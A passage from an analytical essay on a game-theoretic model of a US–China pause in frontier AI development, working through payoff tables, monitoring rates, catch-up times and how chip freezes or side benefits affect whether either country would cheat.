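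| It advances alone and the other does not respond | 20% | 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances alone | 20% | 0.6 |

Both countries do better by pausing than by racing, but each would do best by cheating without being stopped. If monitors expose the cheating in time, the other country resumes development because it would get only 0.6 by waiting, and both countries then get 1.0 from racing.

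Let m be the rate at which monitors would detect a violation, in findings a month, and w the number of months in which a response would still help. The chance that the cheater escapes detection for that long is e^(−mw). Complying is at least as good as cheating if

2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

which requires mw to be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27m. Each gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing (2.5 − 1.0), so neither will pay for a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556 findings a month. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If a country has less time than that to respond, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

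| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings a month needed | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. The countries can sustain the agreement until then, but afterward both would rather race, which is worth 1.0. Nothing visible has changed by then, since both countries have complied and the gap between their models has stayed the same.

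Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If a country needs two months to restart development after a warning, the agreement ends earlier, in month 10.9. Requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research makes pausing safer and more valuable, which extends the agreement to month 25.5.

### What happens when the countries are more alike

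Gan's baseline follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress through diffusion from the leader, and its own research is only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow. Gan also tests followers that do more of their own research but are still six months behind. The table converts their research speeds into equivalent shares of the leader's compute.

| Compute equivalent of the follower's own research | Months to catch up at the start | Agreement can last until |
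|---|---|---|
| 1.7% of the leader's | 12.0 | month 18.9 |
| about 7% | 9.1 | month 8.0 |
| about 18% | 7.6 | month 2.5 |
| 50% | 6.0 | cannot start |
| 100% | 4.4 | cannot start |

A follower with equal compute needs 4.4 months to catch up, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the baseline. Neither country would pay for that much monitoring at the baseline cost. Halving the cost shortens the critical window to 3.45 months, which makes an agreement possible. By Gan's formula, however, the agreement would last only about five months before the catch-up time fell below 3.45 months.

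China has roughly a tenth of America's compute. If it used its chips as productively as American companies do, it would fall between the second and third rows, and the agreement would end between month 2.5 and month 8. The baseline may therefore be too optimistic for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

A longer lead in models can make up for a smaller lead in chips. Gan calculates that, if the follower copies nothing, an agreement could start only if the follower were at least 11.6 months behind with equal compute, 7.3 months behind with half the leader's compute, or 4.9 months behind with a quarter. The same formula implies that if the follower were 93 days behind, the gap that Raschka measured, an agreement could start only if it had no more than about 11 percent of the leader's compute. With copying, the limit would be even lower.

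If the countries are equal in both compute and models, the one that cheats takes the lead immediately. What matters then is how long a lead it needs before the other can no longer recover. Suppose the cheater must cover the ground that a full-speed program covers in its first Δ months. After d months of pause, it could do this in

12 × log₂(1 + (2^(Δ/12) − 1) × 2^(−d/12)) months.

If Δ is 12, the victim has 12 months to respond at the start of the pause, 7.0 after a year and 3.9 after two.

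| Head start needed for a decisive lead | Agreement between equals can last until |
|---|---|
| 6 months | cannot start |
| 9 months | month 5.7 |
| 12 months | month 12.4 |
| 18 months | month 22.8 |

An agreement between equals lasts longer than the baseline agreement between a leader and a follower if a decisive lead takes more than 15.5 months of full-speed progress. If Aschenbrenner is right that months could be decisive, equals cannot trust each other on any terms they would accept. But equality may do no harm if leads are hard to turn into lasting power, as Arbel and Tokson argue.

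Equal prospects in a renewed race also make an agreement more stable. If the leader expects 60 percent of the control instead of half, the follower has less to gain from pausing and more to gain from cheating. The baseline agreement then ends at month 2.9. If the leader expects 45 percent, the agreement lasts until month 25.7.

### How far to trust the numbers

Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and describes the other national values as illustrative too. The 18-month takeoff and the risk figures used to calibrate the model come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offered them "for the sake of example." The level of danger matters much more than the length of the takeoff. Doubling the takeoff to 36 months moves the baseline date only to month 19.1.

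In the scenario behind the model, a race that began at the start of the pause would carry an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, twice the figure in Gan's table of values. At that risk, the leader would rather let the follower win than resume development, so its threat to respond is not credible. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk is low enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement can hold from then until month 10.4. If a full-speed takeoff carries only a 25 percent risk, the threat is credible from the start, but the pause is worth less and the agreement collapses almost immediately. A date such as month 18.9 is therefore best read as an example. The more reliable result is that growing compute shortens the time to respond, which holds in every case Gan tests that starts with any time to respond.

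The model also uses a weak standard of deterrence, because it assumes a country will comply as long as cheating is no better for it than keeping the agreement. At the minimum monitoring rate, a country that cheated at the start would still escape detection 68 percent of the time. A government that would accept only a 5 percent chance of a successful breakout would need about 0.25 findings a month, more than four times the rate either country would accept. Brodie demanded nearly perfect safeguards for any ban on atomic bombs because he considered a concealed monopoly one of the worst situations imaginable. A government that saw AI the same way would be unlikely to accept a 32 percent chance of detecting a breakout.

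However, the baseline may exaggerate what the follower gains by cheating. Gan treats the leader as having lost its position once the follower passes its frozen models. But even if the leader waited out the full 36 months, it would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. Cheating therefore helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself. A follower with equal compute would not have this disadvantage in research speed, which is another reason to expect equality to make cheating more tempting.

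Gan's monitoring costs include the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets it reveals. Daley argues that inspectors checking a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilize its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Better analysis increases this risk because it can extract more from the same data. Governments may then restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance and leads the other side to demand more inspections. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

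Gan's figures leave little room for such costs, since the agreement could not start if monitoring cost each country 74 percent more than the baseline. The leader would probably reach that point first, because it has more valuable methods to protect.

### Equal terms and stable terms

Scher and colleagues write that a halt to AI development must accommodate the strategic interests of both the United States and China. China will probably refuse permanent second place, so equal compute is the obvious offer. In Gan's model, however, equal compute would let China catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. The terms China is most likely to accept are therefore also the most likely to make the United States fear a breakout. A staged ratio, in which China's share rises toward equality, would postpone this problem, but the United States would have less time to respond to a breakout at each stage.

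A freeze on chips would be much more stable. In Gan's analysis, the catch-up time shrinks because compute grows during the pause, so it would stay near 12 months if neither country could add chips. But a freeze would also lock in China's lower rank more clearly than any other offer.

Much depends on how the countries reach equality. The time a follower needs to catch up with frozen models depends on its own compute and what it can copy, not on the leader's compute. China would therefore need just as long as before if the United States cut its stock to China's level, but far less time if China built up to the American level. Gan does not consider this choice, but the result follows from the model's equations. An American cut would also move the difficulty to Washington, which would have to give up about 90 percent of its chips.

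The United States could instead offer China something other than chips, as it offered Japan a halt to fortification in 1922. If an agreement gave the follower trade or access to AI services worth 0.3 on Gan's scale, which it would lose by cheating, its critical window would fall from 6.89 months to about 3.6 months. An agreement with a follower of equal compute could then start at the baseline monitoring cost. This works only if the leader gives up little to provide the benefit. If it has to give up 0.3, its own reason to cheat grows and the agreement fails again.

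An equal cap on training runs would give China equal status in the agreement's text but would not equalize the two countries' chip supplies. The main danger would then be a secret American program, which could move much faster than a Chinese one. In Gan's baseline, China has a fixed 12 months to respond to such a program. When Gan lets that time shrink as American compute grows, and assumes that a 12-month head start is decisive, the agreement ends at month 12.4 instead of 18.9.
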